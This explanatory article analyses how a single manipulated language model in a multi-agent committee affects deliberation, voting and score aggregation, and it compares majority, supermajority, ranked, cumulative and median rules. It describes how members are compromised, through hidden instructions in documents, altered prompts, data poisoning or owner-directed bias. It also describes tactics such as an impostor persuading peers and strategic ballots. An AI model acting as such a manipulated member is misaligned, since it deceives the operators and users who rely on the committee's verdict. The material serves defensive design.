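# Manipulation of individual language models in multi-agent deliberation and voting

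## AI committees and the ways one member can be manipulated

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to write replies to text it is given. A committee of language models is a group that makes a joint decision, by any procedure. Developers use committees to grade the output of other models, check news stories, review code and assess diagnoses. They mostly want greater accuracy, but they also hope to prevent one bad member from deciding the outcome. How well a committee prevents this depends on how it combines its members' answers and on what the members read before they answer.

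### Agents, and why people combine them

Researchers usually call the members of a committee agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the term has no settled definition, and its working description is a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. Committee members are often simpler, consisting of a model, a prompt (the text that sets its task) and whatever documents the operator supplies. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 151 designs for debate among models and found that only 6.0% let the members look up outside sources while they debated.

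The usual argument for combining several models is that they make different mistakes. As *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes it, models from different companies learned from different data, so a majority should outvote most individual errors. The argument goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which says that if each voter does better than chance and votes independently, a majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and approaches certainty. This result depends heavily on independence, which often doesn't hold. The nine models in *Nine Judges* shared so many errors that the panel did little or no better than its best single member. Most designs don't combine different models at all, since 81.5% of those that Motger and colleagues reviewed ran debates among copies of one model.

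Discussion is a separate reason to use a committee. A member that reads another's reasoning may detect a mistake in its own. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, reports that researchers attribute the gains of multi-agent debate systems mainly to this feedback and to members' different perspectives.

### Four ways to reach a decision

Suppose a newspaper uses five models, A to E, to check claims before printing them. They are checking the true claim that a city's new tram line cost more than twice its original budget. On their own, A, B and C answer "true". D misreads a table of costs and answers "false". Someone has manipulated E, so it answers "false" regardless of the evidence.

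In a committee with **separate votes**, each member answers without seeing the others' answers, and a program counts the votes. The aggregation rule is the fixed procedure that turns the answers into one decision. Here it is a simple majority, so the claim passes by three votes to two. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a working committee of this kind, a jury of three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that scored diagnoses proposed by other models. Each member worked alone, without knowing which model had produced a diagnosis, and the jury's score was the mean of the three. The jury's scores generally agreed well with 300 scores from expert panels, though the jury was consistently stricter.

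**Discussion, then a vote.** In each round, the members read each other's messages and may revise their answers. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) built a test system in which members discuss for three rounds by default and then vote. If the vote is tied, they discuss for another round. In the tram case, E might write a fluent argument that the reported overrun confuses two budgets. If this convinces C, the vote comes out three to two for "false". Discussion could also have helped the committee, for example if A had pointed D to the right row of the table.

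Speaking order also matters. Members took turns in 42.4% of the designs that Motger and colleagues reviewed, and an early message can anchor all later ones. In 47.0%, members wrote at the same time and read the results together, which weakens that effect.

In many designs, each member first votes privately, recording its answer before it sees what any other member said. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) formalizes this. Member *i* alone forms a starting belief *x*<sub>i</sub>(0), a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. In each later round, it reads the output of the members it is linked to and states a new belief. Keeping the starting beliefs lets an operator see which members changed theirs. For the tram committee, the record would show that C went from "true" to "false", but not whether C had read a good argument or a merely confident one.

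*12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) advises operators to make a related check of whether final votes simply match the first ones, which would mean the panel only appears to deliberate. The result needs careful interpretation, because members that were right from the start will also keep their first votes.

**Rounds until enough members agree.** The members keep talking until agreement reaches a threshold. Tillmann uses "consensus" strictly, for a situation in which nobody disagrees. Kaesberg used the word more loosely and tested thresholds of 50%, 66% and all members, which for a committee of five means three, four and five. The choice matters a good deal for the tram claim:

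- With three needed, A, B and C settle it at once.
- With four needed, the committee has to wait until D sees its mistake.
- With five needed, E can block the decision for as long as the talking lasts.

Almost every design therefore caps the number of rounds and needs a rule for what happens when the cap is reached. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, sought unanimity first and accepted a supermajority at the turn limit. Under that rule, E can waste time, but four honest members can decide without it.

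Small procedural defaults can give a manipulated member more control over the final answer than its one vote and the agreement threshold suggest. In Kaesberg's consensus designs, once enough members agree, the last member writes the final answer from the latest messages. In the voting designs, if the vote is still tied at the limit, the first member's solution stands.

**One model decides.** A final decider reads the members' answers and gives the committee's decision. In Kaesberg's version, a neutral model that had taken no part in the discussion wrote a new answer from the members' final statements. Commercial products have adopted similar layouts. In Perplexity's Model Council, according to Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026), three models answer a question and a separate model reviews the results. In Microsoft's feature of the same name,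 GPT and Claude each write a full report, a summary marks where they agree and differ, and the user chooses instead of a model.

A final decider need not follow the majority. It might recognize that E's argument is misleading even if four members had accepted it, or accept the argument even if a majority opposed it. Tillmann notes that this arrangement gives the debate a clear end but concentrates power in a single model, whose biases then directly affect the decision.

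In a survey by Motger and colleagues, the group itself made the decision in 52.3% of designs and a judge made it in 39.1%. Another 4.0% combined the two, usually by calling in a judge when the group could not reach a decision. Of the 97 designs with an explicit rule, 46.4% used a majority vote and 20.6% used consensus. The survey included only designs in which models discuss, so these figures leave out committees whose members vote without discussion.

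### How a member comes to be manipulated

A manipulated member pushes a wrong answer, or one that somebody else chose, because that person made it do so. An honest member tries to answer correctly, though it may make mistakes or be persuaded. An honest member can be turned into a manipulated one in four broad ways.

An attacker can manipulate a committee member by hiding malicious instructions in the material it reads. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this agent hijacking when it makes an agent act in ways its user did not intend. A language model receives both its task and its reading material as text, so it can treat part of a web page about tram budgets as a command.

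An attacker can also change the member's prompt. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on groups of agents, models a compromised agent this way. Each of the *N* members has its own standing instructions, *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>. The experimenters add malicious text to member *j*'s instructions. They leave everything else unchanged, including the user's question and the other members' instructions, so whatever goes wrong afterwards starts with member *j*.

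A third way to manipulate a member is to tamper with the model itself. CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems* reports that US officials treat this separately from hostile text that the model reads, and give the example of data poisoning, in which corrupted material enters the model's training. In such cases, the prompt and the documents can look clean.

The last route is through a model's owner and requires no intrusion. If the members of a committee belong to different organisations, one owner may want a different result from the others. For example, the company that built the tram line might supply one of the five models and instruct it to protect the company's reputation. The model would be working as its owner intended, so a security audit that looks for break-ins would find nothing.

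A manipulated member can disrupt the group without trying to persuade anyone. *TAMAS* also tests this case, using what it calls a Byzantine agent, which produces contradictory or nonsensical output. The term comes from distributed computing, where it has a wider meaning and covers a participant that may behave in any way, including lying plausibly.

### A member's own vote and its influence on other votes

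E can do harm both by voting "false" and by writing messages that may lead C to vote "false" too.

A counting rule limits the direct effect of E's vote, since E has only one ballot if each member has one. The rule does not limit E's influence on other members, because C's ballot counts in full however C arrived at it. When C switches, two honest members and one manipulated member vote "false", and the program that counts the votes cannot detect that they do not all rest on separate judgments. Discussion makes this influence possible, while separate voting prevents it because nobody reads E's message. With a final decider, there may be no count to limit E's effect, which then depends entirely on how the decider interprets E's text.

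*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) shows how much the two channels can differ. In its experiment, a team of models chose chess moves. One member was an impostor, and the three honest members voted on its proposals. Over 4,644 impostor turns, no honest member voted for the impostor's move in 68.8% of cases, all three did in 25.4%, and one or two did in 5.9%. Split votes were rare because once two honest members had committed to the move, the third tended to follow.

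Most of these captures did little harm. Of the 634 that the researchers classified by damage, 86.4% worsened the team's position by less than 0.3 of a pawn, partly because of how the experiment selected the impostor's moves. The result is therefore good evidence about how well an impostor can persuade a team, but weak evidence about how much damage it can do. It also implies that an operator cannot find the impostor by waiting for the team to play badly.

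False information did more harm in *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026). One member of a group discussing a news article received invented facts and an opposing position, while the others each received a truthful part of the article. The invented material appeared in 58.9% of the group's final outputs, but only 37.4% of the normal members repeated it in their own conclusions. After three rounds, the discussions retained 19.3% of the critical facts, compared with 46.5% when no member was malicious.

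GPT-4.1, which took part in these discussions, had recognised every invention when it could read the whole article, but the committee members lacked a complete source to check against. A committee whose members all have the full evidence would probably do better, although the experiment does not measure by how much.

A model that makes the final decision is open to the same pressure. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) studied a representative model that consults its peers and then answers for the user. Conformity, meaning movement towards what others say because they say it, substantially affected its decisions, as did the peers' apparent expertise, a dominant speaker and the style of the argument. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) warns that one member could sway several others through the sheer volume of its confident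 text, whether the committee uses voting, consensus or summarising. This is best read as a prediction, because it extrapolates from exchanges between pairs of models rather than measuring committees.

### Error, coalition and shared misleading input

D and E both answered "false" on the first ballot, but for different reasons. D misread a table, and a colleague who points to the right row may well correct it. E will keep its answer whatever the evidence. E's errors also occur on claims that somebody has chosen, perhaps one in a hundred, rather than wherever the model happens to be weak. An operator who sees a single wrong vote cannot tell D from E, and excluding members for being wrong will remove honest ones. C is an even harder case because it is still an honest member when it gives way and argues for E's position, possibly with conviction.

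A coalition is a group of manipulated members that work towards the same result. If someone controls C as well as E, their two votes and D's mistaken one make a majority for "false", even when everyone votes in private and nobody persuades anybody. In a discussion, two members can also back each other up, and an honest member may take this for independent confirmation. A committee that withstands one manipulated member may therefore not withstand two. Researchers treat coalitions as a distinct problem. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), for example, lists studies that look inside models for signs of a compromised agent separately from those that look for collusion or for the structure of coalitions.

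All the members can be honest and still be wrong. If the five models read the same doctored budget document, they may vote five to nil for "false", each accurately reporting what it read. *JuryProbe* (2026) examines a similar case, in which panels judge factual claims without a reference text. Several judges can miss the same corrupted fact, in which case their agreement is poor evidence that the claim is sound. A stricter voting threshold does not help here, and there is no suspect member to remove.

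Instructions hidden in a page can affect one committee member or all of them, depending on who reads the page. If only one of five members opens it, the other four might outvote the manipulated member. If the operator pastes the page into the material for all five, the attacker may influence every vote.

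## Choosing a voting rule: how much one false vote can change

If every member votes in private, a manipulated member can influence the result only through its own ballot. How much that ballot matters depends on the size of the committee, the accuracy of the honest members and the voting rule.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem starts from the accuracy of a majority vote. For a committee with an odd number of members, *n*, each right with probability *p*, the probability that the majority is right is

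$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* members are right, and the sum covers every *k* that makes a majority. If three members are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two in 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%.

Besides independence and better-than-even accuracy, the theorem assumes that there are exactly two answers, each member picks one, and all members are equally accurate (*Bridging Dependence*, 2026). If members are wrong more often than right, voting lowers accuracy. For example, when five members are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 31.7% of the time.

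*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) illustrates how much shared errors can reduce the accuracy of a majority vote. Three classifiers built on the same model labelled speakers at city council meetings with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94.3% of the time. It was actually right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point better than the best classifier. The worked figures below assume independence, so a real committee will usually do worse.

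### When a false vote is pivotal

Now suppose that one member always votes for the wrong answer, while the others are each right 80% of the time.

| Members | Majority right, all honest | Majority right, one manipulated | Chance that the false vote is pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.0% | 32.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 90.1% | 8.2% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 94.4% | 4.6% |

A vote is pivotal if it changes the result, given how the others voted. In a committee of five, the manipulated member's vote is pivotal only when the four honest members split two against two, which happens 15.4% of the time. An honest fifth member would settle 80% of those ties correctly, but the manipulated member settles none of them correctly. The manipulation therefore lowers the committee's accuracy by 80% of 15.4%, or 12.3 percentage points, from 94.2% to 81.9%.

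A committee of three with one manipulated member does worse than a single honest model that is right 80% of the time. The committee is right only if both honest members are right, and the probability of that, *p* × *p*, is less than *p* unless the members are perfect. An operator who expands from one honest model to three to guard against manipulation therefore loses accuracy if one of the three is manipulated. A committee of five with one manipulated member barely beats a single honest model at 80% accuracy, and does worse if the honest members' accuracy is below about 77%.

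These figures also depend on *p* being the accuracy on the claim at hand. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that this is not the same as a model's average benchmark score. A committee that looks very safe in a test on ordinary claims can still be vulnerable if an attacker chooses hard ones. If the honest members are right only 55% of the time on a particular claim, one manipulated member in a committee of seven is pivotal 30% of the time and cuts the majority's accuracy from 60.8% to 44.2%.

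Adding members helps as long as the number of manipulated ones stays fixed. *Jury theorems*, a review, separates two conclusions: larger groups are more reliable, and huge groups are almost certain to be right. Both still hold with one manipulated member, but they can fail if an attacker controls a fixed share of the seats. If honest members are right 80% of the time, a very large committee fails once the attacker holds more than 37.5% of the seats, because the honest members' correct votes are then less than half the total. The attacker needs less than half the seats because some honest members also vote for the wrong answer.

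A close vote is weak evidence that someone has manipulated a member. Five honest members with 80% accuracy split three to two in 25.6% of cases, and in 56.3% if one of them always votes wrongly. Larger committees split even when their majority decisions are very reliable. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that 20 independent members with 90% accuracy produce a correct majority more than 99.999% of the time, yet have at least two members on each side in about 61% of votes.

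The margin partly indicates how far to trust the result. A three-to-two decision is right 80% of the time if all five members are honest, and 73% of the time if one member always votes wrongly.

### Majority, two-thirds and unanimity

An operator can require more than a bare majority and leave the question undecided if neither answer gets enough votes. The table shows the results for a committee of five, again with honest members that are right 80% of the time.

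| Votes needed | All honest: right / wrong / undecided | One manipulated: right / wrong / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (majority) | 94.2% / 5.8% / 0% | 81.9% / 18.1% / 0% |
| 4 (two-thirds) | 73.7% / 0.7% / 25.6% | 41.0% / 2.7% / 56.3% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 32.8% / 0.03% / 67.2% | 0% / 0.2% / 99.8% |

With one manipulated member, requiring two-thirds of the votes instead of a majority cuts wrong decisions from 18.1% to 2.7%, but leaves more than half of all questions undecided. A larger committee leaves fewer undecided. With seven members, one of them manipulated, and five votes needed, the committee decides 65.5% of questions correctly and 1.7% wrongly, and leaves 32.8% undecided.

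Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, measured the same trade-off without any manipulated members. They had 50 copies of Meta's Llama 3 70B answer arithmetic questions, and varied how many had to agree before the committee gave an answer. Raising this threshold increased the share of the committee's answers that were correct from 61% to 88% for multiplication and from 48% to 65% for longer expressions. They also proved that a higher threshold cannot increase the number of questions a committee gets right, because it only withholds answers. They recommend strict thresholds for work such as health care and data annotation, where a wrong answer has serious consequences and some questions can be left without an automated answer.

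Unanimity gives every member a veto, as E had in the tram example. The rule is still useful if the operator decides in advance what happens when members disagree, because a veto then works in only one direction. Suppose the newspaper prints a claim only if all five members approve it. If E votes for a false claim, the newspaper prints it only when all four honest members make the same mistake. That happens 0.16% of the time, whereas under majority rule the false claim would be printed 18.1% of the time. However, E can still block any true claim by voting against it.

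A veto is therefore worth having when approving something bad would do far more harm than blocking something good, and when a person can review whatever the committee blocks. Releasing a payment and running unfamiliar code are likely examples. A veto is a poor fit for the tram story, because the company that built the line wants the claim to disappear and would need only one false vote to block it.

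For alarms, an operator may prefer the opposite rule, where one vote is enough. A manipulated member then cannot silence a warning that an honest member raises, though it can raise false ones. *Measuring Public Participation* shows the same choice in ordinary use, with classifiers that identify which speakers are members of the public. Requiring two classifiers to agree gave the highest precision (93.0% of the speakers labelled as members of the public were correctly labelled). Accepting the label from either of two classifiers gave the highest recall (85.4% of the members of the public were found). A majority of all three gave the best balance between the two.

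### Choosing among several answers

Many committees choose among several answers, often written by the members. A correct answer can then win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among different answers. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues show that in a very large committee of independent copies, the result depends on whether members choose the correct answer more often than the most common wrong one. A manipulated member does the most damage by voting for a wrong answer that honest members are already likely to choose, since a vote for an unpopular one usually doesn't change the result.

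*MALLM* (2025), a software framework for running discussions among models, offers four ways to vote on such answers:

- In **simple voting**, each member votes for one answer.
- In **approval voting**, each member votes for every answer it finds acceptable.
- In **ranked voting**, each member puts the answers in order, and the answer with the best total rank wins.
- In **cumulative voting**, each member divides up to 25 points among the answers.

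The last three rules let honest members express more than a first choice, but they also give a manipulated member more room to exaggerate. Cumulative voting shows this most clearly. Suppose four honest members slightly prefer answer A to answer B and give them 15 and 10 points, while the manipulated member gives all 25 points to B. B wins by 65 points to 60, although A would win a simple vote by four to one. The manipulated member moved the margin by 25 points, five times as much as each honest member did. If the honest members had given 16 and 9, A would have won by 64 to 61. The rule therefore gives more influence to members that overstate their confidence and less to honest members with mild preferences.

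Approval voting has a similar weakness when honest members approve too many options. If all four approve both A and B, and the manipulated member approves only B, then B wins five to four.

Under ranked voting, a manipulated member can put the strongest rival to its preferred answer last. Suppose each answer's positions are added up and the lowest total wins. Three of four honest members rank the answers A, B, C, D, and the fourth ranks them B, A, C, D, so A has 5 and B has 7. If a manipulated fifth member voted B, A, C, D, A would still win by 7 to 8. If it votes B, C, D, A instead, it adds 4 to A's total and only 1 to B's, and B wins by 8 to 9. C and D, which nobody puts first, make this possible by widening the gap between the top and the bottom of the ballot. In a committee whose members propose the answers, a manipulated member could propose some of these extra answers itself.

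No voting rule removes the problem entirely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that always pick one winner from three or more options, allow every option to win and make no voter a dictator. Under any such rule, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting its preferences. In a majority vote between two answers, misreporting gains nothing, because the most a manipulated member can do is vote for its target. An operator who can turn a question into "is this claim true or false?" therefore limits the attacker to one ordinary vote.

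Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, built a test of how well models find such opportunities. Each case is an election with five voters and three to five options, and a program tries every possible ballot for one of the voters. So far they have published baselines but no results for language models. In elections where some false ballot would help, a ballot chosen at random helped in 12.8% of cases under a ranked rule equivalent to the one above, 18.7% under approval voting and 26.9% under simple voting.

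Ranked voting may thus offer some protection against a clumsy attacker, but an attacker that can calculate will find the useful ballot under any of these rules. The comparison also doesn't show how often opportunities for manipulation arise, because the researchers deliberately made half of their 600 elections manipulable.

In this test, the voter sees everyone else's ballot before casting its own. Hiding ballots until everyone has voted would make it harder to tell which rival to put last. It would not prevent the attack on cumulative voting, because the best way to help B win is to give B all 25 points, no matter how the others vote.

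### What happens to accuracy

The choice of rule might still affect ordinary accuracy. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) used MALLM to compare the four voting rules with majority, two-thirds and unanimous consensus, changing nothing else. Three copies of Llama 3, each playing a different expert, discussed questions from six datasets. With the small 8-billion-parameter version, consensus did better on factual knowledge by an average of 2.8 percentage points, while voting did better on reasoning by 13.2 points.

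The second figure depends mostly on one dataset of murder mysteries, where voting led by 26.4 points. On another reasoning dataset, it led by 0.2. Kaesberg warns in the longer thesis version that the small model had trouble following the instructions for the mysteries under consensus. With the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, consensus was slightly ahead on the mysteries, 60.9% to 59.6%, and voting kept a large lead only on a reading-comprehension dataset. In most comparisons with the larger model, a single copy that reasoned step by step did at least as well as the committees.

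Approval voting stood out because it often ended in ties. On a broad knowledge test, 59% of its discussions reached the five-round limit without a winner because members tended to approve nearly every answer. Simple voting settled 99.3% of cases on the first ballot. The first member's solution stands when a tie isn't broken, so approval voting often let that member decide. An attacker who controlled the first member would only have needed the others to keep approving nearly every answer.

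Kaesberg and colleagues also found that, under simple voting, accuracy rose slightly as they added committee members and fell slightly as they added rounds of discussion before the vote. Results improved by up to 3.3% when every member first drafted its own answer, and by up to 7.4% under a stricter design that limited communication between members.

They suggest that consensus is less open to manipulation by one member, because several members have to accept a statement before it becomes the answer. That is plausible, but they did not manipulate any members, and their consensus rules also let the last member write the final text. For a committee that may face an attacker, the differences in accuracy are too small and inconsistent to outweigh the differences in how much a false ballot can change the result. Simple voting is the safest of the four voting rules because it gives every ballot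 a fixed weight.

### Mean and median scores

Committees that grade work often give numerical scores. Suppose five members score a report out of 10. The honest members give 7, 7, 8 and 8, and the manipulated member gives 0. The mean is 6, whereas the honest members alone would have averaged 7.5. The median, the middle score when the five are put in order, is 7. If the pass mark is 6.5, the manipulated member's score makes the report fail under the mean but not under the median.

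With the mean, one manipulated member of five can change the result by up to 2 points on a ten-point scale by giving 10 instead of 0. In a jury of three, like the one that averaged scores for hospital diagnoses, one member can change the result by up to a third of the scale. With the median, one manipulated member of five can only move the result between the two middle honest scores, here 7 and 8. Two manipulated members cannot move the median outside the range of honest scores, but three can set it to any score on the scale.

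The median isn't always harder to move than the mean, however. If the honest scores are 3, 5, 8 and 9, a manipulated member can place the median anywhere from 5 to 8, but the mean only from 5 to 7. The median protects a committee well when the honest members roughly agree, but when they disagree widely, an attacker can move it anywhere in the gap between the middle scores.

### RoPoLL

Many graders score several qualities at once, such as correctness, clarity and helpfulness. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) extends the median to this case. It starts from PoLL (Verga and colleagues, 2024), a panel design that reports the mean of its judges' scores.

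They describe bad scores with a contamination model. For each answer, judge *i* behaves honestly with probability 1 − *α*<sub>i</sub>, and its scores vary around the true ones without bias. With probability *α*<sub>i</sub>, its scores come from some other source. They assume nothing about that source, so it can be a deliberate attack or an accident, such as a program recording zeros because it could not read a judge's reply. They also assume that the judges are independent given the true scores.

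Under this model, the shift in the mean equals the average, across judges, of each judge's contamination rate times the typical error of its bad scores. If one judge in three returns 0 on 30% of the answers that deserve an 8, the mean score for all answers that deserve an 8 drops by 0.8 on average. Adding judges dilutes the error, but a bad score that is extreme enough cancels this out, so the researchers call the potential bias unbounded. That is true only if the program accepts scores outside the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, the bias is limited but can still be large.

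RoPoLL keeps the judges but combines their scores with the geometric median instead of the mean. If each judge's set of scores is a point in space, the geometric median is the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. To find it, the program starts at the mean, weights each judge by one divided by its distance from the current location, and calculates a new weighted mean. It repeats this until the location stops moving, which takes microseconds. Judges far from the others end up with little weight. When each judge gives only one score, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

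Taking a separate median for each quality would be simpler, but it can miss unusual combinations of scores. Suppose the true scores for two qualities are both 2.5 out of 5, and a bad judge returns 0 and 5. Each score is possible on its own, but the pair is far from what the honest judges gave. Another alternative is to drop the most extreme scores before averaging, but the operator then needs to know roughly how many judges are bad.

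The geometric median withstands bad scores from fewer than half of the judges, such as one in three, two in five or three in seven. No rule of this general kind can do better, since a corrupted majority can imitate honest judges that agree on a different answer. If two of three judges are within some distance of the true scores, the result is within 1.15 times that distance of the true scores, whatever the third judge does. With three good judges out of five, the factor is 1.34, and it grows without limit as the share of bad judges approaches one half.

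Acharya and colleagues tested the rule with scores from 13 openly available models on three benchmarks. They formed four committees of three judges and corrupted each judge's scores on randomly chosen answers, at rates from 0% to 50%. They measured root-mean-square error, the typical distance from the reference scores with extra weight on large errors.

One attack randomly set the score for each quality to the lowest or highest possible value. At a 30% corruption rate, on a benchmark with human ratings from 0 to 4, a committee with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.18 using RoPoLL and about 1.45 using the mean. A single model with 675 billion parameters had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. The comparison with the single model favours the committee, because no other judges' scores can offset the single model's corrupted ones. The committee's error was about 19% lower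 with RoPoLL than with the mean, which is a better measure of what the rule contributes.

Another attack used scores far outside the scale. At a 40% corruption rate, the mean's error reached 4,951, while RoPoLL's was 9.2. Scores within the scale could not have caused an error even as large as 9.2. At that rate, about 35% of answers have at least two corrupted judges out of three, more than any such rule can withstand. Whichever rule they use, operators should reject scores outside the scale, which would prevent most of this damage.

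In the abstract on the ICML conference site, Acharya and colleagues report improvements of one to three orders of magnitude for both kinds of attack. This overstates the result for the attack that stays within the scale. When the corrupted scores were all zeros, or a mirror image of the true ones, the two rules differed by at most 0.3 for the committee they examined most closely.

Using RoPoLL instead of the mean adds little error when no judge is corrupted. Across all the committees and benchmarks, RoPoLL's error on clean scores was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and the median increase was 0.9%. The mean also did slightly better when the researchers added random noise that leaned neither way, as statistical theory predicts. But judges also make lopsided errors without an attacker. On one benchmark, the smallest model's replies were unreadable 33% of the time, and each failure was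 recorded as a row of zeros.

The experiments corrupted scores at random, whereas a real attacker would choose its targets. The guarantee for one bad judge in three also covers targeted attacks if the other two judges are accurate. It does not directly apply when judges discuss their scores first, because a manipulated judge could then influence the other judges' scores as well as its own.

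## Choosing the members: shared errors and how jurors are picked

The worked figures for voting rules assumed independent mistakes, but language models often get the same questions wrong. These shared errors make a committee less useful even without an attack, and they change how much influence a manipulated member has.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Models from rival companies learn from much of the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. A correlation of 0 would mean the errors had no linear relationship, and 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. The paper suggests that overlapping web text, similar training on human feedback and a common basic architecture may contribute. The figures probably overstate the problem for committees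 that check facts, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once.

Some shared errors come directly from the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that large text collections contain many factual errors, which models can reproduce. Models can also share a general leaning. When *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four model families the same questions about 300 writing systems, their answers differed from the expected rates in almost the same directions and by almost the same amounts.

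*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that figure as 60% on some benchmarks. The overlap was larger between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. Part of it may be harmless, since some wrong answers are nearly right and better models may be more likely to choose them. Still, an operator who replaces every member with the strongest available model may gain accuracy but make the members' errors less independent.

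The operator's set-up can add to the problem. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested whether a model's answers to different questions tend to be right or wrong together. They did when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt, but not when the answers were drawn independently. A poor choice of examples can therefore spoil a whole batch of answers, and may do so for every member if they all read the same examples.

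### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would be worth as much as the committee's correlated ones. The usual formula comes from survey statistics:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

Here *n* is the number of members and *r* is the average correlation between two members' errors. Averaging *n* independent votes divides their variance by *n*, but correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. Nine members with *r* = 0.4 are therefore equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.2, or about 2.1, independent votes. However many members the operator adds, this number stays below 1/*r*, which is 2.5 here.

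*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured *r* for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. The majority label among 100 people counted as the right answer.

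| Dataset | *r* | Effective votes | Committee right | Best single model right | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

Agreement among the nine members was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would have been if their errors were independent. They were wrong on 9.1% of the 319 MNLI items where they were unanimous, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent members.

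Even on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes. This suggests that although many of the items may be ambiguous, the models' shared errors are not all reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. People make shared errors too, but fewer of them, and ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

Weighting the votes closed little of the gap between the committee's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent members. One standard method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each member's reliability from the pattern of votes, without knowing the right answers. On MNLI it lowered accuracy to 70.7%, since it can rate members that share mistakes as reliable. Weighting members by their measured accuracy gave 72.2%. Across all the tests, the best stable method closed 10.5% of the gap. A method based on the correlations between members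 closed 20.6% on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

Adding more members does not help much either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 models on the same three kinds of task were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes for finding the majority answer, and between 2.3 and 3.75 for estimating how people's opinions divide.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate what would happen in an endlessly large committee. In their model, each vote depends on a hidden score, part of which all members share. If each member is right with probability *p* and the hidden scores have correlation *ρ*, the error rate of a majority approaches

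$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They found that *ρ* averaged about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. For members that are right 80% of the time, this corresponds to an *r* of about 0.37, close to the nine-judge result. A single such member is wrong 20% of the time and an infinite committee 13.9%. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that under the same assumptions no rule for combining the votes can do better.

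### What one false vote does when errors are shared

A single manipulated member doesn't necessarily hold half the power in a committee whose five members are worth only one or two votes. The table compares three committees of five in which each honest member is right on 80% of questions overall.

| When honest members are right | Effective votes | Majority right, all honest | Majority right, one manipulated | Chance that the false vote is pivotal |
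|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time, independently | 5 | 94.2% | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| Always on 75% of questions, 20% of the time on the rest | 1.25 | 76.4% | 75.7% | 3.8% |
| Always on 60% of questions, 50% of the time on the rest | 2 | 80.0% | 72.5% | 15.0% |

In the second committee, shared errors lower accuracy by 17.8 percentage points, and manipulation lowers it by only 0.8 more. The four honest members outvote the manipulated one on the easy questions, but most of them are already wrong on the hard ones, so the false vote usually joins a majority that would have won without it. The committee is less accurate than any one of its honest members alone, yet a test that replaced one member with a saboteur would show almost no drop in accuracy. That small drop is not evidence of good protection, because the committee is right only 5.8% of the time on the hard questions, which an attacker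 would choose, even when every member is honest.

The third committee has an *r* of 0.375, which is closer to what researchers have measured. Its members guess on the hard questions, so they often split evenly, and the false vote decides the outcome almost as often as in the independent committee. The effective number of votes doesn't by itself show how much a manipulated member can do, so an operator should also count how often the honest members come within one vote of a tie. The nine judges disagreed on 681 of their 1,000 MNLI items, so they were far from voting as a block, although many of those splits were probably lopsided.

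### Setting the threshold when mistakes have different costs

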